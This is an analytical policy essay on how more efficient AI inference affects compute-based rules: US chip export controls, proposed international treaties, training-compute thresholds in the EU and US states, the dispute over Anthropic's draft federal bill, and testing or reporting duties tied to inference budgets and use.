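Token prices are only one limit on crimes committed with AI agents. Scammers also need phone numbers, bank accounts and people to contact, and defenders can use cheaper agents to screen messages or find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI and METR score agents on one task at a time, so their results can't show how much harm ten times as many agents would do.

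## What does faster inference do for someone with a fixed stock of chips?

If serving a model becomes three times as efficient, a fixed stock of chips can serve as much as three times as many chips could before. Training speeds up too, but by less, because only part of training is generating text. Some rules and proposals limit chips instead of training runs. These limits are based on the hardware, so they don't account for either gain.

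### What US export controls measure

The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips need a licence for export. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,824. It performs twice as many eight-bit operations, but each counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same. An operator who switches from 16-bit to eight-bit numbers can therefore get much more output from a chip without changing its TPP.

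TPP is a poor guide to decode speed, which usually depends more on memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly accounts for this. Since January, officials have reviewed applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, rather than presuming they would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

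NVIDIA's H200 meets both conditions. It has the same TPP as the H100, so a rule based on TPP alone would treat the two chips as equal, but the H200 reads memory at 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35. By Erdil's formula, it would produce about 69 tokens a second for a single user of Llama 3 70B, compared with 48 on an H100.

Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, but the January conditions set no maximum for it. They do limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

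A second rule closes a gap in the first, which let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company. The rule is interim and open for comment until January 2027. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

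Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule applies when a data centre supplies "significant" computing to such companies. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold for certain data-centre access as 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. The stated aim is to stop companies from countries of concern using US chips to train advanced models. But TPP doesn't depend on whether a customer trains a model or runs one, or on how good the customer's software is.

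### Ten thousand chips doing the work of thirty thousand

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s, and each produces 1,000 tokens a second from a particular model, for a total of 10 million. If better software triples each chip's output, the total rises to 30 million. The company would have needed another 20,000 chips to reach that with the old software. Those chips would have raised its total TPP from about 158 million to 475 million, while the better software leaves it unchanged.

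For pre-training, the company still has the equivalent of 10,000 chips. Pre-training processes existing text many tokens at a time, as prefill does, so it leaves much less arithmetic capacity idle than decode. But more efficient serving can free chips for pre-training. If 6,000 of the chips were serving customers and 4,000 were training, a threefold gain would let 2,000 chips serve the same customers. The 4,000 freed chips could join the training run and double its size, if the links between them were fast enough. The additional training would count toward a training-compute threshold.

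Whether this weakens export controls depends on what they are for. The January conditions are partly meant to keep China's advanced computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. The controls can't stop the software from spreading, because vLLM and SGLang are open source. But if companies in both countries triple their output per chip, the ratio of Chinese to American output stays the same. If the aim is instead to keep Chinese companies below some absolute amount of AI work, the same tripling means that a limit on chips would have to be two-thirds lower to have the same effect.

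A threefold gain is also optimistic for a company that can get only older chips, since the large recent gains came mostly on new chips. Export controls that limit a company to older hardware may therefore also keep it from the largest software gains, unless its software was poor to begin with.

Several proposed international agreements limit hardware in a similar way. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four specify thresholds, and three of those limit processing speed as well as total training compute. One of them, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), suggests a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. The cap applies to the speed of the whole cluster, so an operator could triple the model's output through faster inference without getting closer to the cap.

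### Faster generation inside training

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps. The model writes answers to a set of problems, software scores the answers, and the developer's system adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The first step is ordinary inference, and with long chains of reasoning it can take most of the time. Speeding it up leaves the other two steps as slow as before:

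overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of time spent on generation and s is the factor by which generation speeds up. If f is 70 per cent and s is 3, the whole run is 1.9 times as fast. A run that took 70 days would take about 37. Generation would then account for 44 per cent of the time, so speeding it up further would help less.

| Share of time spent on generation | Generation 2 times faster | Generation 3 times faster | Generation takes no time |
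|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 10.0 |

Speculative decoding is harder to use here because the main model's weights change throughout the run. The acceptance rate of a drafter trained on the original version falls unless the developer keeps updating it, which also takes time. Speculation helps most late in each generation step, when the short answers have finished and a few long ones are delaying the next step.

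Faster generation hardly changes the FLOP used by a given number of training steps. But if the developer uses the full 70 days to do 1.9 times as much reinforcement learning, the FLOP for that stage rise by about the same factor. This increase would show up under a rule based on total training compute, but not under one based on the number of chips.

Generation makes up nearly all the work of producing synthetic data, so the gain is closer to the full factor of three. The company with 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours to generate a trillion tokens with its old software and about 9 with the new. If it keeps only the best tenth, a trillion usable tokens would take about 4 days instead of 12. Training on those tokens would take as long as before.

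Good synthetic data is worth this effort because good human text is scarce. Forethought estimates that the indexed web has about 30 times as many unused tokens as a GPT-4-level model trains on, but much of that text is poor. A developer can have a model write many proofs or programs and keep those that pass an automatic check. For essays, the developer can run several rounds of editing and grading, though no check on essays is as reliable.

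### Could a model be trained on its own best work?

Ord's larger concern is that a developer could repeat this process. The developer lets a model think for a long time, which gives better answers than the model could give immediately, and then trains a new model to produce those answers directly. The developer then repeats both steps with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

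DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its model evaluated each position in a single pass, and a search program called the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search. After 36 hours, the system with search had passed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had stopped improving, with a playing strength of 5,185 on the Elo scale. The best humans rate in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final model scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

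A language model may not improve this way for long, because many questions, unlike games of Go, have no result that software can check. Ord also warns that the process could level off quickly, need ever larger models or take years of engineering. Faster inference shortens each round but doesn't raise the level at which improvement stops, so AlphaGo Zero would have reached the same plateau sooner.

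Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers of language models are doing this, and found the preconditions but not the loop. One precondition is a shift towards small models trained on a lot of text, which take little compute to run. For a given amount of training compute, researchers can estimate the number of weights that gives the best performance. Relative to that number, new models have been shrinking by about 42 per cent a year. The other precondition is a fall in the price of running a broad set of benchmarks at a given score, by a median factor of 73 a year. The average factor is 32,000, but it drops to 27 when Ruiloba Portilla leaves out one unusual score level.

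Both trends have ordinary explanations. A company with many customers would want a small, cheap model even if it weren't generating training data, and the fall in price comes largely from new models. Developers train on model-written answers, but public data can't show whether repeated rounds keep producing better models.

### More users, and more for the largest users

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. More people or companies can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including those who spend the most, can get better performance for the same money (the performance effect). Large investors therefore discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

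They built the model for training. One of their examples is an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to a certain accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect carries over easily to inference. Suppose three operators have 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips and run the same open-weight model, and a project needs as much output as 2,000 chips produce with current software. Only the largest operator can do it now, but if everyone's serving becomes three times as efficient, the middle one can too. None of them has to train a model, so access can spread faster than it would through cheaper training.

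The performance effect applies only in part. The largest operator now has the output of 30,000 chips, still ten times as much as the middle one. But the weights are fixed, and longer reasoning eventually stops improving the answers. If that happens at the output of 5,000 chips, the largest operator can use the gain to produce more answers but not better ones. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller investors to catch up when performance reaches such a ceiling. They add that leaders could still use their larger supply of inference for defence, for example by running more copies of a model or running them faster.

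Their model also assumes at first that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, though they later relax this assumption. Leading companies may keep their best training methods secret, and they could do the same with serving software. An operator with good private software would then get more inference from the same chips and weights than one without it.

### MIRI's proposed limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has proposed a treaty that combines limits on training with limits on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a halt to the development of more capable general AI. People could keep running existing models, under monitoring.

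| Proposed limit | Level | What a threefold serving gain would change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | A permitted model does more for the same money |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10^23 FLOP | Permitted reinforcement learning finishes sooner |
| Approval and monitoring of training runs | Above 10^22 FLOP | The same, for smaller runs |
| Chips allowed outside monitored sites | 16 H100s or the equivalent | They produce as much as 48 did |

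Faster inference affects the limit on further training least, because that limit counts FLOP. For a model with 70 billion weights, generating a token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP and training on it takes about 4.2 × 10^11. The limit therefore allows reinforcement learning on about 180 billion tokens, however fast the chips generate them. With the speculative decoding from the earlier example, it would allow slightly fewer than 160 billion, because rejected drafts also use FLOP. Data that a developer generates before the run may escape the count, since the treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. *Keep the Future Human* also counts the compute used to train any larger model that supplied the data.

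The chip limit is more vulnerable to faster inference. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That estimate assumes the chips run at half their peak speed, much faster than they usually run when generating text, so it already allows for much faster text generation during reinforcement learning. But it covers only training, not how much an unmonitored cluster can do with an existing model. If inference became three times as efficient, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s to keep that output the same. Scher and colleagues consider eight a possible future limit, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

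The limit on large training runs could also need to be lowered. At the exchange rate of 1.4 to 1, cutting the price of tokens to a third is equivalent to using about 2.2 times as much training compute. To offset that, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla recommends allowing for such gains when setting the thresholds. But a lower limit would apply only to new models, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. Cheaper inference would make those models more useful too, and the treaty would let people keep running them.

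The treaty would let the head of its technical body tighten the FLOP and chip limits immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council on which the United States and China each have a veto.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better training methods could otherwise make the cluster that inspectors need to find three times smaller each year. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the restriction covers inference algorithms. But the draft article lists training methods and chip design without mentioning serving software, so it is unclear whether someone could still publish a better drafter for speculative decoding.

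Monitors could also slow the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it, enough for text but not for a training run spread over many groups. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip and about four bytes of text per token, a group would send out roughly half a megabyte a second. Sending Llama 3 70B's weights to another group at that speed would take about 38 hours, which makes joint reinforcement learning impractical. But synthetic data is also text, so the links would carry it as easily as answers to customers. If each chip served three times as many tokens, the group would still need only 1.5 megabytes a second.

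## Should the training threshold itself be changed?

A regulator could respond to cheaper inference by lowering the training threshold, but that would also cover many models that are no cheaper to run than before. It could instead lower the threshold every year at a set rate, adjust each model's compute for efficiency, or add inference to the count. All three depend on quantities that regulators can't measure well. A better reason to lower the threshold is that developers need less training compute each year to reach the same level of ability, whether or not inference gets cheaper.

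### The case for counting training compute

Heim and Koessler defend the training threshold as a first filter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, explains why compute suits this purpose. Training any model requires compute, developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and inspectors can check it afterwards. Compute also correlates with performance, since models trained with more of it make fewer errors in predicting text.

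Large amounts of compute are so expensive that a threshold can exempt small companies, universities and individual researchers. The table gives the rough cost of reaching three thresholds, assuming that an H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed and rents for $2 an hour. These costs exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

| Training compute | Who uses or proposes this threshold | H100-hours | Chip rental |
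|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI, for its ban on new training runs | 0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | 70 million | $140 million |

A developer with 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so nobody gets there by accident.

Early notice is useful because new abilities can appear suddenly. During the development of GPT-3, the smaller models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. But according to the article, all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because for many tasks a nearly correct answer is still a failure.

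The article recommends treating the training-compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", not as a measure of danger, because compute misses some risks altogether. Regulators should also have a way to update the threshold, it argues, since better algorithms lower the amount of compute a capable model needs.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. Epoch AI explains how the link has weakened. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Later stages of training now matter much more, and a FLOP can add more capability in one stage than in another. A developer can therefore raise a model's capability well beyond what its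 training compute suggests while staying below the threshold.

Some of this criticism fits the revoked US order better than current European law, which also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The later stages of training are also becoming harder to overlook. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training has grown tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase makes the two equal and nearly doubles the total, and that increase would count toward a threshold on total compute.

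Epoch AI also accepts much of the defence. It agrees that the most capable models will probably still come from the developers who spend the most on compute, and that a filter only has to find those models. But the compute that regulators count could come to contribute so little to a model's capability that it no longer identifies the leaders. Updating the threshold from time to time would work if better pre-training methods were the only change, but Epoch AI doubts that this is enough, because nobody knows how much capability each newer kind of training adds or how the different kinds interact.

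### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, and the cost of serving it later falls fivefold. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute, then for a user with a fixed budget, the model performs like one trained with 3.2 times the compute, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. As the exchange rate rises from one to two orders of magnitude, this figure falls from 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. All of these figures are above the European threshold and well below California's.

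This example favours the argument that compute rules have a blind spot, because it assumes that extra tokens still improve the answers and that the whole bill falls fivefold. If only half the bill falls fivefold, the user can buy 1.7 times as much work, and the model performs like one trained with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

| Change to the rule | Does it cover the model? | What else does it cover? | Can a regulator measure it? |
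|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes, even if serving never gets cheaper | Every model between the new threshold and the old one | Yes, with the present count |
| Lower it every year | After two to three years at the pace of serving gains, or within about a year at the pace of training gains | More models from smaller developers each year | The count, but not the right rate |
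| Use "effective compute" | Yes, if the adjustment includes serving | Other models that are efficient to train or to run | Only by testing performance |
| Combine training and inference | Yes, if users buy more tokens | Popular models of modest ability, if the rule counts all use | Not before release |

### Lowering the threshold, once or every year

The European threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to offset the whole efficiency gain. The Commission could apply the new threshold with the training-compute count it already uses. But the lower threshold would cover the model as soon as its training ended, even if no one served it more efficiently. It would also cover Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and every other model trained with that much compute.

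There doesn't seem to be a published count of the models that lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would add. In mid-2025, there were 33 disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 50 to 100 above 10^24, so the change would have added fewer than about 70 then. The number is probably larger now, since Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass even the present threshold during 2026.

Some of the added developers would be small, because 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP costs only about $4.5 million in chip rental. An easy exemption could limit the burden on them. *thoughts on sb 1047* describes one from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. A developer who determined that a model couldn't cause massive harm could claim the exemption by sending the state an explanation.

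A lower threshold would also have to apply to models already in use. Serving costs fall after training ends, so a rule for new models alone would miss the model in the example. If costs fell sharply again, regulators would have to lower the threshold again.

A fixed schedule of cuts would give developers more notice, but lawmakers would have to choose the rate. Judging by the tests on unchanged chips, serving software might raise output by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, which at the same exchange rate is equivalent to 1.3 to 1.5 times the training compute. A threshold that fell at this pace would take two to three years to drop from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Such a schedule would keep up with a gradual fall in costs but not a sudden one, such as the 4.4-fold saving from turning on multi-token prediction in one test of DeepSeek R1.

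Better training methods would justify much faster cuts. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* puts the annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance at two- to sixfold. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 at the slowest of these rates and 4.6 × 10^22 at the fastest. A run of 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $65,000 at the same rental price, so the fastest schedule would soon cover university groups.

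Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If a law targets a fixed level of danger, its threshold should fall. But the AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. If that growth has continued, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and rose at the same rate would now be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the threshold is meant to keep up with the most advanced models, the French and German request to raise it makes sense. More efficient serving is little reason to oppose that request, since it makes the leading models cheaper to run too.

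### Adjusting for efficiency

Effective compute is a model's training FLOP multiplied by a factor for how efficient the developer's methods are compared with those of a reference year. A version of SB 1047 used performance to apply the same idea. To account for better algorithms, it also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if they were expected to perform as well as 2024 models trained with more than that.

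An adjustment for training methods alone might cover the model in the example. Its effective compute would pass 10^25 FLOP if the developer's training methods were more than twice as efficient as those of the reference year, but more efficient serving would not affect the result. An adjustment that included serving would multiply 5 × 10^24 FLOP by 3.2 and put the model over the threshold because of its serving efficiency. This is more precise than lowering the threshold for everyone, because a model with the same training compute but inefficient serving would stay below it.

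But serving efficiency depends on who runs the model. Companies host the same open weights on different chips and at different speeds, so one set of weights would have many effective counts. A developer could even cross the threshold because another company installed a better version of vLLM.

SB 1047's comparison with older models avoids that problem, but a regulator would have to choose the tests, the number of tokens the model may use, and the 2024 models to compare it with. Few models had used more than 10^26 FLOP even by mid-2025, so the regulator would have hardly any to choose from. The rule would in effect become a capability test, and an inspector could no longer use training records to check whether a model is covered. Developers could forecast the result before training, but they couldn't account for serving methods invented later.

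### Putting training and inference in one number

A combined measure could be a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = log T + w × log I

T is training compute, I is inference compute, and w is the weight given to inference. At an exchange rate of 1.4 to 1, w is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Taking the logarithm of Epoch AI's formula for total output, I × T^c, and dividing by c gives the same score, with w equal to 1/c.

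The result depends on what I measures. If I is the FLOP used per task, the score stays the same when serving becomes cheaper but users buy as many tokens per task as before. If they buy five times as many, the score rises by about 0.5 (using base-10 logarithms), as much as if training compute had grown 3.2-fold, and the model crosses the threshold. This seems right, because the score rises only when users get more from the model.

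Speculative decoding is an exception to this pattern. In the earlier example, it uses 55 per cent more FLOP per token, which would raise the score as much as a 1.4-fold increase in training compute would, without improving the answers. Counting tokens instead of FLOP would solve this problem, but it would count a token from a small model the same as one from a large model.

If I is instead all the inference that a model performs for all its users, the score mostly reflects popularity. A thousandfold increase in use would raise the score as much as a roughly 140-fold increase in training compute. A popular chatbot trained with 10^23 FLOP could score higher than a little-used model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

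A regulator can't know either version of I before release, when a first filter is most useful. Users choose how much computation to spend on each task. Total use appears only in companies' private records, and for models with open weights nobody has the total. Published figures are too coarse to fill the gap. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites Google's report that inference took 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, but that figure doesn't show how much computation any one model used.

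The weight w also varies. According to the same paper, the best way to use inference compute depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the task. Once a model's score has levelled off, extra inference compute doesn't raise it, so the correct weight is zero.

### The American dispute over 10^25

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal rules. The rules would cover developers that build models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less training compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

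A draft bill based on the framework became public in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" and said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 17 October in a post that opened by asking "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

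At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside the company. David Sacks responded that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden developers of less capable systems with costs that richer companies could absorb more easily. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reports his remarks, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

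Anthropic's revenue and spending test addresses much of this objection. Under the framework, a start-up that earns $20 million and spends $100 million on research has no extra duties, however much compute it uses for training. A well-funded start-up could grow enough to meet the $1 billion spending test, which gives some support to Sacks's "eventually". The objection would be much stronger against a bill that applied the compute threshold without also considering the developer's size.

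Safety advocates criticized the draft for other reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, because, for example, the draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would require the Commerce Department to get a court order to block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

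Hashim also notes that both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. A federal threshold would then replace the states' thresholds, so an error in setting it would matter more.

Anthropic's framework wouldn't cover the example model, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, however cheap it became to run. If Congress lowered the compute threshold to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP and kept the revenue and spending test, the law would cover the model when a large company trained it, without adding duties for small developers. The law still wouldn't cover the same model from a company with $50 million in revenue, which could probably afford the $7 million in chip rental. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would go further and base the trigger on the developer, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or compute, instead of on any feature of a model.

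Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said during the dispute that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If that figure includes all the compute that California's law counts, most of a leading developer's models that year fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. The figure may not include it all, because, as the Institute for Law and AI's article points out, there is no agreed way to measure training compute, and estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP, where Sacks puts the frontier, would miss these models too.

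McCandlish's statement is evidence that 10^26 FLOP is a weak threshold, but it doesn't show an effect of cheaper inference. The models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that would still be true if the cost of serving them had never fallen.

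## What can rules attach to when a model is run?

Rules on running a model can attach to its test results, how much people use it, the company that develops it, or the records that companies keep. Safety tests at several spending limits account most directly for cheaper inference, because testers can repeat them when the same money buys more tokens. Published benchmark costs would show the lower price, but not what the model can do with more tokens. With duties tied to scale of use or checks on customers' usage records, a regulator would usually learn that inference had become more efficient only after customers had used the gain to buy more output. None of these proposals works well for models that people download and run privately.

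| Proposal | Trigger | Who reports | What a regulator would see if serving became five times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at stated budgets | A set fall in the cost of a task | Developer | New scores for the same money |
| Duties tied to scale of use | A level of users, revenue or inference | Developer or host | Usually nothing until use grows |
| Company-based rules | Yearly spending on AI research | Developer | The same companies covered as before |
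| Customer checks and usage records | A new or very large customer | Cloud company or model provider | More tokens per customer, if customers buy more |
| Disclosure of compute by purpose | A date | Developer, with an auditor | A smaller share of chips serving customers, unless they buy more |
| Published benchmark costs | Publication of a score | Whoever runs the test | A lower price for the same score |

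### Testing at several budgets

Caparelli Piochi proposes safety tests that account for the inference budget. A developer could, for example, publish a model's scores at $10, $100 and $1,000 per task, and repeat the tests once the cost of a task falls by a set factor.

Suppose a model's tokens cost $10 per million and a tester allows $1,000 for each of 100 tasks. The model can then use 100 million tokens per task, and the whole test costs up to $100,000. If the price falls to $2 per million, anyone can buy the tested level of ability for $200 a task. $1,000 then buys 500 million tokens, and nobody has tested what the model can do with that many.

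Because each token is now cheaper, a retest with 500 million tokens per task again costs up to $100,000. The same test would have cost $500,000 at the outset. The developer can skip the larger test if scores have clearly levelled off, as they did on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. If scores are still rising at the highest budget, cheaper tokens will probably make the model more capable in practice.

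Large budgets also take time to use. At 100 tokens a second, a model would need about 58 days to write 500 million tokens in one sequence. The tester would have to run many attempts in parallel, which helps on only some tasks. Testers should therefore publish the cost, the number of tokens, the number of attempts and the time allowed. Stating the time also helps when a provider makes a model faster without cutting its price, because the model can then do more before a deadline.

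How soon a model is retested depends on how far its running costs must fall to trigger a retest. If serving software improves by the 1.4 to 1.7 times a year estimated earlier, a fivefold fall takes three to five years. Better chips might shorten that to two or three years, but many developers will have replaced the model by then. With both kinds of improvement, a twofold fall would take roughly one year. The regulator would also have to add up all the falls since the last test, or a developer could avoid a retest by cutting costs in small steps.

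The choice between list prices and the developer's internal costs also matters. Developers rarely cut the list prices of existing models, so a trigger based on list prices might never apply, even if a model became cheaper to run. Outside customers then couldn't buy more tokens for their money, but the developer's own staff could run the model at the lower internal cost. Only the developer knows that cost, so a regulator would have to require its disclosure.

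The main objection is that any budget is somewhat arbitrary. An attacker with one valuable target may spend far more than $1,000, while most users spend far less. Testing at several budgets reduces this problem but costs more, and the tests need skilled staff.

### What developers have already agreed to

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps providers show they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* already covers part of the proposal. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so the European Commission expects a small number of providers to need it.

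Signatories agree to run light tests at suitable points in a model's life, and inference compute is one suggested way to define those points. In their full tests, they agree to bring out the model's abilities by methods such as adjusting the compute used for each answer. Their efforts to do so must at least match what likely misusers could do. If those people can use five times as many tokens, the tests should account for that.

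Signatories also send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and update it if something materially undermines that explanation. One example in the chapter is a material change in capabilities through an "increase in inference compute". If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it should finish the new assessment before release. If customers start buying more tokens because prices have fallen, the provider probably only has to update the report within a reasonable time.

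The chapter's examples of reasons to update a report do not include a fall in cost. However, each report must list foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold, and a provider could include a fivefold fall in the cost of a task. If that happened, the provider would have to update the report and carry out a full new risk assessment. A cost trigger is therefore possible without amending the code.

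Providers also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including when the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" haven't changed. A provider might argue that this exception covers a model that has only become cheaper to serve, but the chapter weakens that argument by listing "rapid inference", access to computing power and the number of users among the possible sources of risk.

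Some company policies also mention cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model can meet it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of competitive. A model that could do all this work at eight times the cost of the staff would meet this test without further training if more efficient inference halved its cost. The threshold also has an alternative test, based on the pace of AI progress, that doesn't depend on cost.

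Anthropic reassesses its models mainly on a schedule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. If serving software improves at the estimated pace, a model's output per chip would rise by only about 20 to 30 percent in six months. This schedule would therefore keep up with gradual gains, but a sudden gain could go unassessed for months.

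Companies can change voluntary policies, though. The advocacy group ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

### Duties tied to scale of use

A law could impose more duties on a provider as people use its model more. This approach suits harms that grow with use, such as fraud. The EU's user count and the American revenue tests already roughly measure scale.

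Revenue and customer numbers don't reliably show how much a model is used when token prices fall. If a provider cuts its price to a fifth and its customers buy five times as many tokens, its revenue and number of customers stay the same.

Regulators who measure inference directly must choose what to count. In the NVIDIA researchers' tests of Llama 3.3 70B, speculative decoding with EAGLE-3 made the model 1.9 times as fast and multiplied the main model's FLOP per token by about 1.64. The table applies those figures to a service that starts at 100 on each measure.

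| Measure | Before | With speculative decoding and the same use | If customers spend the saving on more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens produced | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| Chip-hours | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| FLOP | 100 | 164 | 312 |

If use stays the same, the token count stays level, chip-hours fall by almost half and FLOP rise by 64 per cent. If customers then buy 1.9 times as many tokens, the total counted against a limit on chip-hours would not grow, but the total counted against a limit on FLOP would more than triple. Among other methods, larger batches reduce only chip-hours, while prefix caching reduces both chip-hours and FLOP.

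Tokens are the best of the three for measuring output, but a token count doesn't reflect the size of the model. A regulator could correct for this by multiplying the number of tokens delivered by twice the number of weights the model uses per token. This gives the FLOP that ordinary decoding would have needed to generate the text, whatever serving method the operator uses. The provider would have to tell the regulator how many weights the model uses per token, a number many companies keep secret.

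Reporting usage would take little extra work for companies that sell access to models, since they already count tokens for billing. The main objection is that heavy use doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A popular homework helper might produce more text in an hour than a criminal group needs in a year. A usage threshold therefore makes more sense for duties such as monitoring for fraud than for deciding which models need tests for dangerous abilities.

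### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative.

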